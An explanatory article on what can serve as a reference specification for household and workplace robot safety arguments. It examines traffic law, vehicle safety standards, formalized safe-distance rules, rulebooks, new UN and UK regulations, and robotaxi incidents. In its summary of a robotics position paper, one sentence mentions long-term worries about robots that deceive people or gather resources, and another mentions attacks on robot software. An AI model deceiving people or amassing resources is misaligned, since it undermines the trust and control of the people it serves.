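# What can stand in for traffic law in safety arguments for household and workplace robots

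## What a safety argument needs from a statement of correct behavior

Traffic law requires an automated car to stop at a red light. Neither the manufacturer nor the passenger chose that rule, and the engineers who build the car, the regulator who examines it and the pedestrian at the crossing can all look it up. When an owner asks a household robot to tidy the living room, the robot may find a half-full glass on the table, a heap of papers on the floor, a charger that may belong to a guest, and a blanket near a space heater. No public text lists the right thing to do with each of them, and the owner has views but has mostly not stated them.

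A safety argument is the chain of claims and evidence for the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers call its documented form a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), an announcement from UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes a safety standard for driverless vehicles, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, argument and supporting evidence that developers begin during design and maintain through the system's life. Nearly every safety argument includes a claim that the system behaves correctly, and that claim is meaningless without a statement of what correct behavior is. A reference specification is such a statement, and people can judge both a system's design and its conduct against it.

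When a machine replaces a human operator, the regulations that governed the operator are an immediate source of specifications, as Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*. Vehicles have such regulations: the Highway Code for cars and the Rules of the Air for aircraft. These rules were written for human readers, and replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" leaves them just as ambiguous. (The next section describes how engineers make such rules exact.) But people have long managed with the ambiguity. Sogokon and colleagues note that a driving examiner applies a personal reading of the Highway Code and watches for violations. Software testers would call the examiner a test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an observed behavior passes or fails a test. There is no equivalent test for tidying rooms, so robot developers have no examiner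 whose practice they could copy.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or an unattended stove. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed a system to operate in, such as certain streets in dry weather. A fallback state is the condition a system moves to when it cannot safely continue its task. For a car, this usually means stopping, preferably out of the way.

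Even the idea of a fallback state, which a machine enters when it cannot handle a situation, depends on a view of correct behavior. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews, in some cases because a vehicle had immobilized itself in a situation it could not handle. Emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of interference, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody definitively traced an injury to any of these incidents, but they delayed and distracted crews. A stopped car is at least a familiar object, with a familiar place at the side of the road. A robot that freezes while it holds a pan of hot oil, or while an old man leans on it to get out of a chair, has not reached a useful fallback state.

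The operational design domain (ODD) raises a similar difficulty. A human driver notices when conditions are too bad to continue, but an autonomous system has to enforce its own limits, and Koopman and Widen explain why a learned model may fail to detect that it has passed them. For example, a model can classify yellow tape around an emergency scene as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat, without recognizing that the tape means "keep out". The limits are even harder to write down for a home, where a visiting toddler makes the same kitchen a different environment.

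### How three vehicle standards define safety

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". A malfunction is a failure or a behavior that departs from the design intent, so the definition does not cover dangers in the design intent itself.

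ISO (2022) addressed that gap with a second standard, ISO 21448. ISO notes in the introduction that the older series rests on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe. The new standard keeps the older definition of risk and adds "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. These hazards come either from technical limits, such as the range of a sensor, or from an "insufficiency of specification", which means that the requirements are incomplete or wrong, so a system can meet them and still be dangerous.

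UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the current edition of the standard UL 4600, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a full safety case. It covers more kinds of loss, including damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Koopman and Widen report that it defines an item as safe when the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The people who write the case therefore decide what "safe" means and then argue that they have achieved it. The standard gives them long lists of prompts to make them consider awkward conditions, but UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

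None of these definitions contains a rule for correct driving. ISO 26262 refers to what society finds acceptable, ISO 21448 defines "intended behaviour" as whatever the developer considers the nominal functionality, and UL 4600 leaves the threshold to whoever writes the safety case. For road vehicles, traffic law supplies much of what is missing, in a text that the developer did not write.

A recall that Koopman and Widen describe shows that judgments of safety can depend on traffic law as well as on risk. A manufacturer had programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software worked as designed, but the US road safety regulator treated the feature as a safety defect. Koopman and Widen then imagine a study showing that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and so lower the total risk. They expect that people would still see an unreasonable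 risk, because the manufacturer would be automating a violation of the law. From such cases they conclude that "safe" ought to mean satisfying a set of constraints, including legal and ethical ones, with a limit on total risk as only one of them. They concede that such constraints may reduce net safety, and someone who cares only about the number of injuries has reason to object. The same dispute could hardly arise over a household robot, because a manufacturer with a favorable risk estimate would have no public rule like the stop sign law to answer to.

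### Adequacy and conformance

ISO's standard example of an insufficiency of specification is an adaptive cruise control whose requirements are incomplete about the distance to the car in front. The vehicle follows dangerously closely, even though every component works and the system passes every test against the written requirements. In a second example, engineers leave an uncommon road sign out of the specification, and the system cannot process the sign when it encounters one.

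A safety argument should treat adequacy, which is whether following the specification would keep people safe, separately from conformance, which is whether the robot follows it. For example, a family might give its robot the rule "put the kitchen knives in the drawer". The robot does so every evening, but the drawer is at the height of a two-year-old, so the robot is conforming to an inadequate rule. The family then changes the rule to "keep sharp things out of the child's reach", which is adequate, at least for preventing cuts. One evening the robot fails to conform to the new rule by leaving a pizza wheel on the coffee table, because its model does not class a pizza wheel as sharp.

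The two also need different evidence. A thousand successful trials of the drawer rule would not show that the drawer is too low. To discover that, someone has to think about who lives in the house and how they get hurt, or wait for injuries and learn from them. Rules also often become harder to test as they become more adequate. Anyone can check whether a knife is in a drawer, but the better rule needs a test oracle that can determine what is sharp and how far a child can reach. Several of the candidates for replacing traffic law have this problem.

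Cars have at least a rough external check on adequacy. ISO 21448 gives the example of deriving an acceptable level of risk from traffic statistics, expressed as one accident per a given number of kilometers. The corresponding unit for tidying, cooking and helping someone to bed is not obvious.

### Robots that take open-ended instructions

Most robots at work today do not pose this problem. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines that repeatedly spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards. The task of such a machine is already nearly a specification of correct behavior. The problem arises with robots that run on learned models and accept instructions in ordinary language. One common design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction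 into robot motion. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalist robot as one that takes a task instruction and observations from several kinds of sensor, and changes something in the world.

Such machines are only beginning to reach customers. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, was due in American homes at the end of the year for $20,000, or $499 a month. Human operators would steer it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) described an agreement to put the Apollo humanoid into the warehouses of the logistics company GXO over four years if trials succeeded. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500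 humanoid shipments in 2024 and a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. While a person is steering a robot like NEO, their ordinary sense of how to behave in someone else's home can stand in for the missing specification, but it stops doing so as the robot becomes more autonomous.

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. This assumes that somebody can sort the movements into right and wrong ones. In a paint shop they can do so by measurement, but in a living room they need a reference specification before they can compute the 99%.

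The sorting is difficult because many different kinds of things can go wrong. Sinha and colleagues group them under three headings, the first of which is contextual hazards, where safety depends on the surrounding situation as well as the robot's physical state. Some of these hazards are physical in the traditional sense, such as collisions, falls and excessive force. Engineers can describe them mathematically as a set of physical states that the robot and its surroundings must never enter, and control methods have relied on that description for decades. Other hazards are semantic, meaning they depend on what objects and situations mean. Examples are serving peanuts to a person who is allergic and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and extremely hard even to define a state space in which they could be written. They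 add that harm from a semantic mistake tends to come later. A tester watching the robot lay the blanket down would see a gentle, collision-free movement, and the fire could start after the tester has left.

The second heading, misalignment, covers behaviors that violate the values of the people concerned or of society even though the user meant no harm. The robot may form a bad plan, such as cutting a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. It may carry out a good plan badly, such as by crushing the chips when it picks up a bag of them. Or its action may contradict its sensible-sounding plan. Sinha and colleagues also include rude gestures, robots that feel unsafe only because nobody can predict them, and long-term worries about robots that deceive people or gather resources. The third heading, adversarial actors, covers users who deliberately misuse a robot and outsiders who attack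 its software or spy through its cameras.

Their paper is a position paper with examples and no incident counts, so it doesn't measure how often these hazards occur. It does show why they multiply as robots become more versatile. A robot that can clean a kitchen on request can mix bleach and ammonia, which a paint robot cannot do, and the request "clean the kitchen" will not include a warning against it. Every new skill brings unstated conditions like this, so the instruction alone is an insufficient specification almost by default.

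Sinha and colleagues expect the safety case for a generalist robot to rely heavily on evaluation, mostly offline in simulations and question-answering benchmarks, because testing dangerous situations in the real world is itself dangerous. They want automatic scoring, with failures graded by severity. This makes the test oracle even more important, because someone must specify the standard of correctness before a program can score millions of simulated episodes.

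### Five functions of a reference specification

Traffic law does several separate things for a safety argument, and a replacement might do only some of them. The following list is original analysis, not taken from any standard or paper.

1. Designers know what to build. An engineer can turn "stop at a red light" into a requirement before the first prototype moves.
2. Testers get a verdict. They can compare what the vehicle did with what the rule required, and two testers will usually agree.
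3. Other people know what to expect. A pedestrian steps into the road because cars stop at red lights, and needs no knowledge of who made the car. Sinha and colleagues treat predictability as part of feeling safe around a robot, but a motion can only match expectations if people have some.
4. After an accident, the parties have something to settle responsibility by. Koopman and Widen recount how a robotaxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren on. The green light did not excuse the robotaxi, because the road rules required it to yield.
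5. The statement comes from an authority other than the manufacturer, so the manufacturer cannot adjust it to fit what the product happens to do.

A manufacturer can provide the first two alone, with an internal requirements document and a test suite. It can partly provide the third by publishing the document, though a visitor to the house will not have read it. The fourth is more doubtful, since an injured visitor has little reason to accept a standard that the manufacturer wrote. By definition, the manufacturer cannot provide the fifth, which affects how useful the others are. If a robot passes every test its manufacturer devised, an outsider has trouble telling whether the robot is very safe or the tests are easy. With cars, an outsider can compare the developer's "intended behaviour" with the traffic code.

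An independent rule can still be inadequate. A legislature can pass a bad rule, and the company that built a robot probably knows more about how it fails than any outside body does. Traffic law also performs some of the five functions better than others. Sogokon and colleagues stress that the duty of "reasonable care" is ambiguous. A court can still apply that duty after a crash, but an engineer has to decide what it means before programming a car to follow it.

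## How traffic rules become requirements and tests for automated vehicles

An engineer has to make many decisions before a computer can follow even a simple traffic rule, such as the duty to keep a safe distance. Under the German road traffic regulation (StVO), the distance to the vehicle ahead "must generally be large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly (translation from *SanDRA*, a 2025 paper on automated driving). The rule does not specify a distance or define "suddenly", so a program cannot follow it as written.

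Other codes are similarly unclear about following distance. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind many national codes, requires a "sufficient distance". Rule 126 of the British Highway Code gives two different minimums. Drivers should never get closer than the overall stopping distance, which the Code puts at 96 meters for 70 miles per hour. They should also allow at least a two-second gap on fast roads, which is about 63 meters at that speed.

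### From the sentence to a distance

Engineers usually interpret the duty by imagining two braking cars. The front car brakes hard until it stops. The rear car keeps its speed while its driver or computer reacts, then brakes too. The original gap was safe if the cars never touch.

A car that slows steadily from speed v at deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The rear car covers its own braking distance plus whatever it travels before it reacts, and the front car's braking distance gives it extra room. The minimum gap is therefore

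d = v_r t + v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f)

where d is the gap in meters, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars in meters per second, t is the rear car's reaction time in seconds, and a_r and a_f are the two decelerations in m/s², written as positive numbers.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a reaction time of 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 30 meters before it brakes and 75 meters while braking. The front car travels 56.25 meters while braking. The minimum gap is 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 meters.

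The formula compares the cars' stopping positions, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. With equal starting speeds, this cannot happen if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, because the rear car is then never slower and the gap is smallest once both have stopped. *SanDRA* accordingly assumes that the front car brakes harder. If we swap the two braking rates, the formula gives a safe distance of 11.25 meters. But the gap would shrink by 12 meters in the first four seconds, when both cars would still be moving at 6 m/s, so cars that started 11.25 meters apart would collide.

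Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff dealt with such cases in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They worked through the possible relative positions of the two stopping distances and proved which gaps exclude a collision. They used Isabelle, a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their proof settles the mathematics, but it cannot settle which values to put in. The StVO sentence fixes neither the reaction time nor either braking rate, and the result depends heavily on them:

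| Assumptions, both cars at 30 m/s | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Reaction time 1 s, rear car brakes at 6 m/s², front car at 8 m/s² | 48.75 m |
| As above, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| As above, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 60 m |
| As above, but the reaction time is 2 s | 78.75 m |
| As above, but the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 86.25 m |
| As above, but the front car hits an obstacle and stops dead | 105 m |

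(Each row changes one assumption in the top row.)

Some of these choices are engineering questions, such as how well the rear car brakes on worn tires. Others are legal, such as whether a car that hits a wall has "braked suddenly", and whether the law requires a driver to allow for the best brakes on the road or for typical ones. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in these choices, because other drivers tend to cut in front of a car that leaves a long gap.

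A wrong choice makes the specification inadequate in the sense of the previous section. A good modern car can brake at about 10 m/s² on dry asphalt. If the front car brakes that hard, and the automated car is following exactly 48.75 meters behind and brakes at 6 m/s² after one second, it hits the front car at about 42 km/h. The automated car conformed to its written requirement until the front car began to brake.

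### From the distance to a verdict

The requirement also has to state when the distance applies. If another driver cuts in 20 meters ahead, the automated car is too close because of the other driver's maneuver, and braking hard to restore the gap could endanger the car behind. The word "generally" in the StVO allows for such cases without listing them.

Engineers write conditions of this kind in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich published a version of the rule in 2020, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Simplified, it has this form:

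always ((the other car is in front, in the same lane, and did not cut in during the last t_c seconds) → gap ≥ d)

The arrow means "implies", and t_c is the time the automated car has to restore its distance after a cut-in, another number that is not in the StVO sentence.

A runtime monitor is a program that evaluates such a formula while the car drives. It needs the car's own speed, the gap and the speed of the car in front, so errors in those measurements affect its result. In the 48.75-meter example, a sensor that overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated minimum by almost 4 meters. Sampling also causes errors, and *MakSafe* (2026) notes that many formal methods evaluate safety only at evenly spaced moments. A monitor that checks only past behavior can detect tailgating but can't help the car avoid it. *MakSafe* presents a framework that also checks rules against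 predicted future behavior.

Some developers build the check into the car's decision-making. In *SanDRA*, a large language model proposes driving actions, and the system combines each one with the formalized traffic rules before verifying it. Because the rules are formulas outside the model, the verdict does not depend on the model's interpretation of terms such as "safe distance." If the rules were in the prompt instead, the model might interpret them ambiguously and would have to apply them through its own implicit reasoning.

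Testers can use the same formula as a test oracle. They simulate thousands of drives in which the car in front brakes or another car cuts in, and a program uses the formula to pass or fail each one. Signal temporal logic, a variant for measured quantities such as speed, also lets them score how far each drive is above or below the limit. A gap of 45 meters when 48.75 is required scores −3.75, and a search program can look for situations that lower the score further.

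The results then become evidence in the safety case. The top claim might be that the vehicle keeps a safe distance everywhere in its operational design domain. Supporting that claim requires a legal opinion on the interpretation, brake tests for the value of a_r, data on other vehicles for a_f, a proof or tests of the monitor, and results from simulation and the road. Passing millions of simulations supports the claim that the vehicle conforms to the rule, but not the value chosen for a_f. Engineers often diagram the links between claims and evidence in Goal Structuring Notation, which *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes as widely used for automated vehicles. That paper also discusses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, one of several formal driving models that define safe distances.

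To judge whether a rule is adequate, developers can at least consult crash data. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarizes documents on vehicle regulation, describes research that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The research used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes speed) scored 0.832. This supports the view that the rule is right to regulate distance. However, that distance shrinks before any rear-end crash, so a high score is partly unavoidable, and the score does not show that 48.75 meters is enough.

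### How much of the traffic code engineers have formalized

The safe-distance rule is one of the easier ones, because it concerns positions and speeds. Rizaldi, Althoff and colleagues moved on to overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They wrote some of the German overtaking rules as abstract formulas, leaving terms such as "safe distance" undefined, then gave each term an exact meaning and generated monitoring code from the verified definitions. This covered only part of one of the StVO's more than fifty sections. Althoff's group formalized fewer than a dozen rules for interstates in 2020 and published a set for intersections in 2022. The group also had to consult court decisions, because the legal text alone did not determine the formulas.

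In Britain, Alves, Dennis and Fisher formalized a few of the Highway Code's junction rules, built them into a software agent that represents the vehicle, and suggested changes to the rules. They found some terms indeterminate, such as "large enough" in Rule 170, under which a driver should wait for a gap large enough to cross safely. An engineer can calculate this gap much like the following distance, but must also predict what the approaching driver will do.

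Writing a traffic rule as a formula can also change its meaning. *ROMAN* (2026), a paper on testing automated vehicles, reproduces an existing formalization of a Chinese rule about turning right at a red light. The formula applies when the light is red, the car is turning right, a stop line or junction is near, and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. It then requires the car's speed to exceed a threshold at some point within a set interval. But the Chinese rule only permits the turn, so a cautious car that waits for green would break the formula without breaking the law. A test engineer might accept the stricter requirement as a check against needless waiting.

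Formalizing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models to speed it up. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system by Manas and colleagues that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic with explicit time limits. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules in four stages into Prolog, a logic-based programming language. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from laws and regulations.

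This translation happens before the car drives, so a lawyer and an engineer can inspect the result. The review also describes a riskier arrangement, in which a language model receives the current situation and the relevant rules and adjusts each action as the car drives. Nobody can check those interpretations in advance. Offline translation is also risky, because a wrong formula consistently produces wrong verdicts. The translator also needs values for t, a_r and a_f. Choosing them is a policy decision for the manufacturer, and if a model fills them in, probably nobody will notice that the decision was made that way.

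### Rules that conflict

Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid center line, and its driver is standing beside it. The automated car behind can wait and lose time. It can cross the line, which gives the van driver plenty of room but breaks the rule against crossing. Or it can stay in its lane and squeeze past, which puts the van driver at risk.

Traffic law settles some conflicts between rules. Under the Vienna Convention, road signs and signals prevail over other traffic regulations, and traffic lights prevail over priority signs. Drivers resolve many other conflicts by judgment because the law doesn't rank the rules involved. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposes a way to write that judgment down.

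A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly the outcome violates it, with zero meaning no violation. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. A large violation of a lower-ranked rule therefore never outweighs a small violation of a higher-ranked one.

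In the example of the broken-down van, suppose clearance from people ranks first, the solid line second and progress third. Squeezing past is the worst option because it leaves the least clearance. Waiting is better than crossing the line because the line rule outranks progress, so the car will stay behind the van until a tow truck arrives. If the engineers instead rank progress above the line, the car will cross it. The order can also be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules are unranked. If the line and progress are unranked relative to each other, neither waiting nor crossing is preferred, and the software needs another way to choose.

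Censi and colleagues showed which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it, so a company could start with general priorities and add details for one city. They also pointed out that the method is not specific to driving. Someone still has to supply the rules and rank them. The highest priorities are uncontroversial, since almost everyone puts avoiding injury above obeying lane markings. Reasonable people will disagree about the lower ones, for example about how long a car should hold up traffic before it crosses a lane marking.

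Other researchers use defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which an exception can override a general rule. The survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes its use for resolving conflicts among traffic rules. This resembles legal reasoning more closely than ranking the rules does. For example, "Do not cross the line, except to pass an obstruction when the road is clear" can stay one rule with an exception, though someone still has to write that exception.

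### What regulators require

Regulators have made traffic law part of the specification for automated vehicles, mostly by referring to it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at speeds up to 130 km/h, requires the active system to comply with the traffic rules for driving in the country of operation, including those on responding to emergency and enforcement vehicles (paragraph 5.1.2). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to fully automated vehicles, requires the system to "comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". Manufacturers applying for approval must also document how they verified "the respect of traffic rules".

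Neither clause makes an exception for when following a rule would be dangerous. The closest EU provision is a separate duty to adapt to safety risks and give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". An engineer could reasonably infer from it that a car may cross a solid line to avoid a child, but the regulation does not specify when. The UN regulation defines an "evasive lane crossing" as an emergency maneuver across a lane marking, so its drafters expected cars to depart from normal lane-keeping in some emergencies.

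On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognize each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also covers countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". The systems must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

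Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. The global technical regulation binds nobody directly. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each country that is a party to the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and can give written notice that it will not. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

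The new rules will not supply the missing values in the safe-distance formula. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance limits. The manufacturer justifies its own choices in a safety case, and authorities can audit them and ask for more tests. This avoids writing a bad number into law but makes it harder for outsiders to compare manufacturers. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, the British government has already listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessments that correspond to no requirement.

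The vaguer duties also need interpretation. The draft UN regulation prohibited unreasonable disruption of traffic, but a car that joins a highway or waits to turn across oncoming traffic makes other drivers adjust their speed. British officials therefore proposed guidance to clarify that such normal interaction is acceptable (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

Some tests for automated parking are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes two under the heading "Compliance with traffic rules". In one, a car about to leave a parking space must give way to a passing vehicle. In the other, the car meets another vehicle at a junction and must respect the right of way. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

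The manufacturer has more influence over distance, however, because it specifies both the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system "is able to detect and react to". Testers place that object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or on a ramp. Under the written test, a system that can't detect a toddler could therefore be tested with a larger object, although a sensible authority would use its power to demand additional scenarios.

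China is trying to cover the whole traffic code. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes a method from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks and uses 398 evaluation criteria, with tests in simulation, at closed sites and on public roads. Evaluators were already using the findings in a pilot project for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Sweden has used a simpler approach for road trials. *Compliance with the Swedish Traffic Ordinance (1998:1276)* (2020), from the transport agency Transportstyrelsen, lists situations from the ordinance, and the applicant explains how the vehicle will comply in each.

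Some products may be unable to comply fully with traffic rules. A regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that such a system's maneuvers might not fully comply because the rules are complex and vary between countries. The regulation relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate, which is not possible in a driverless car.

### What supports the code besides its text

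A traffic code would be much less useful without road markings, signs and signals. Markings show a car where its lane is, and signs and signals show many of the rules where they apply. Road authorities have to keep all of these visible to drivers and vehicles. But FHWA, the US federal highway agency, points out that many regulations, such as default speed limits and permission to turn right on red, are implicit and may have no local sign. Drivers are supposed to know them already.

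An automated vehicle needs traffic laws in a form it can use. Garrett, Ma and colleagues studied the obstacles to a US database of traffic laws for automated vehicles in 2020 and 2021. In November 2024, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, proposed an electronic repository of traffic rules that are not shown on physical signs, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA has listed compliance with the laws of multiple jurisdictions as a possible topic for its next guidance.

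Licensing gives road users some assurance that other drivers know the rules. Irvine (2023) describes a license as proof that a driver knows a region's traffic rules and can follow them, and argues that an automated system likewise needs certification against well-defined rules. A short driving test reveals much more about a person, who already understands what a child chasing a ball is likely to do, than about a learned driving system. This is one reason regulators ask for so much other evidence about these systems.

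Enforcement gives drivers a reason to follow the rules and shows how seriously a society takes each one. Running a red light in China costs six penalty points, and *ROMAN* uses official penalties as a baseline for ranking the severity of violations in tests. But the point at which penalties begin can be a poor guide to what a rule requires. On German roads, the graduated penalties for following too closely at speeds above 80 km/h begin when the gap in meters falls below a quarter of the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h that is 27 meters, little more than half of the 48.75 meters in the worked example, so a car designed to the penalty threshold would tailgate.

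Drivers also rely on what they expect of each other. The StVO prohibits the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason, so the driver behind can expect hard braking to be rare. In dense traffic, many drivers leave less than the calculated gap and rely on seeing several cars ahead. If an automated car keeps its 48.75 meters there, other drivers will repeatedly move into the gap, and the car will have to fall back each time to reopen it.

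## The careful human as a standard where written rules run out

Traffic law leaves a great deal to the driver. Human drivers know what fire hoses, barrier tape and injured people are, so legislators never had to explain them. Robotaxis lack some of this knowledge, and the incidents Koopman and Widen collected show what the written rules leave out. The vehicles broke traffic rules, missed conventions that human drivers share, or did things that no careful person would do.

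### What was missing in the robotaxi incidents

In the most serious incident, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath.

In California, where this happened, traffic law requires a driver involved in an injury to stop immediately and give reasonable help. Moving out of the traffic lane is also sensible after many minor collisions. But no legislature has needed to tell drivers to find out where the injured person is before they move the car. The vehicle lacked this ordinary care. If it was required to move to the side of the road after a collision, it met that requirement, and the requirement was insufficient. The pedestrian reached the robotaxi in an unusual way, and the company tried to present the event as an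 unforeseeable freak accident, but a car that has just hit someone should always check where they are.

Written rules cover only part of the problem of blocked emergency crews described in the first section. The robotaxi that collided with a fire truck broke the rule on yielding to sirens. But crews also rely on behavior that the rules do not spell out. A human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another route, and drivers sometimes break normal road practice to let an ambulance through. A robotaxi that does neither might not violate any specific rule. Koopman and Widen suggest writing some of this behavior down as constraints. For example, a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes when a fire truck with active sirens is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. It should also avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

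Robotaxis have also driven into closed areas. One dragged downed power lines and yellow barrier tape along the street, and another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A rule already bars drivers from closed roads, but crews often improvise the closure by stringing up tape, or by putting "road closed" signs in some lanes and leaving another open for construction vehicles. The rule then depends on drivers knowing by convention that the open lane is not for them. People stay away from downed power lines because they know electricity is dangerous.

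A better specification would not have prevented every incident. One robotaxi hit the back half of an articulated bus because its tracking system followed only the front half. The rule against hitting buses was adequate, but the car did not comply with it.

### The careful and competent driver

Human drivers make all of these mistakes too, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. When they do, a court does not need a specific rule against driving into wet concrete. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. This is an open standard, so the court has to work out what such a driver would have done.

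Britain has now extended the standard to automated vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction and "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, so obeying traffic law is only part of the test. For the other part, the government must write a *Statement of safety principles* (2024) designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act applies the same standard to people who take back control from an automated car. They commit no offense through what the car did earlier unless they also contribute by driving below that standard afterwards.

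Ministers, not the manufacturer, write the principles. They must consult representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

The UN's new regulation for driverless systems, discussed in the previous section along with its traffic-rule clause, has similar wording. It requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", according to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). That paper, published on June 17, 2026, contains the draft British principles. Slightly shortened, they state that self-driving vehicles should:

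1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times, including during unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
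8. interact safely with emergency services and respond to their instructions
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
10. take account of the territory where they operate

Traffic law accounts for only the first of the ten. A car that dragged a pedestrian would violate the third and seventh even if it had broken no traffic rule. The eighth covers the blocked emergency crews. The tenth requires developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers to use data from unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers.

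The Act would have allowed a higher standard than the careful and competent driver. The government kept to that driver, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard and partly to match the UN regulation. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never get tired. The government answers that the careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

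### Behaviors as benchmarks

The draft principles describe behaviors because ministers must decide whether to authorize a vehicle before it has enough of a record for crash statistics to inform the decision. In the department's workshops, members of the public also tended to describe good driving by what drivers do, though many found "careful and competent" ambiguous without further explanation.

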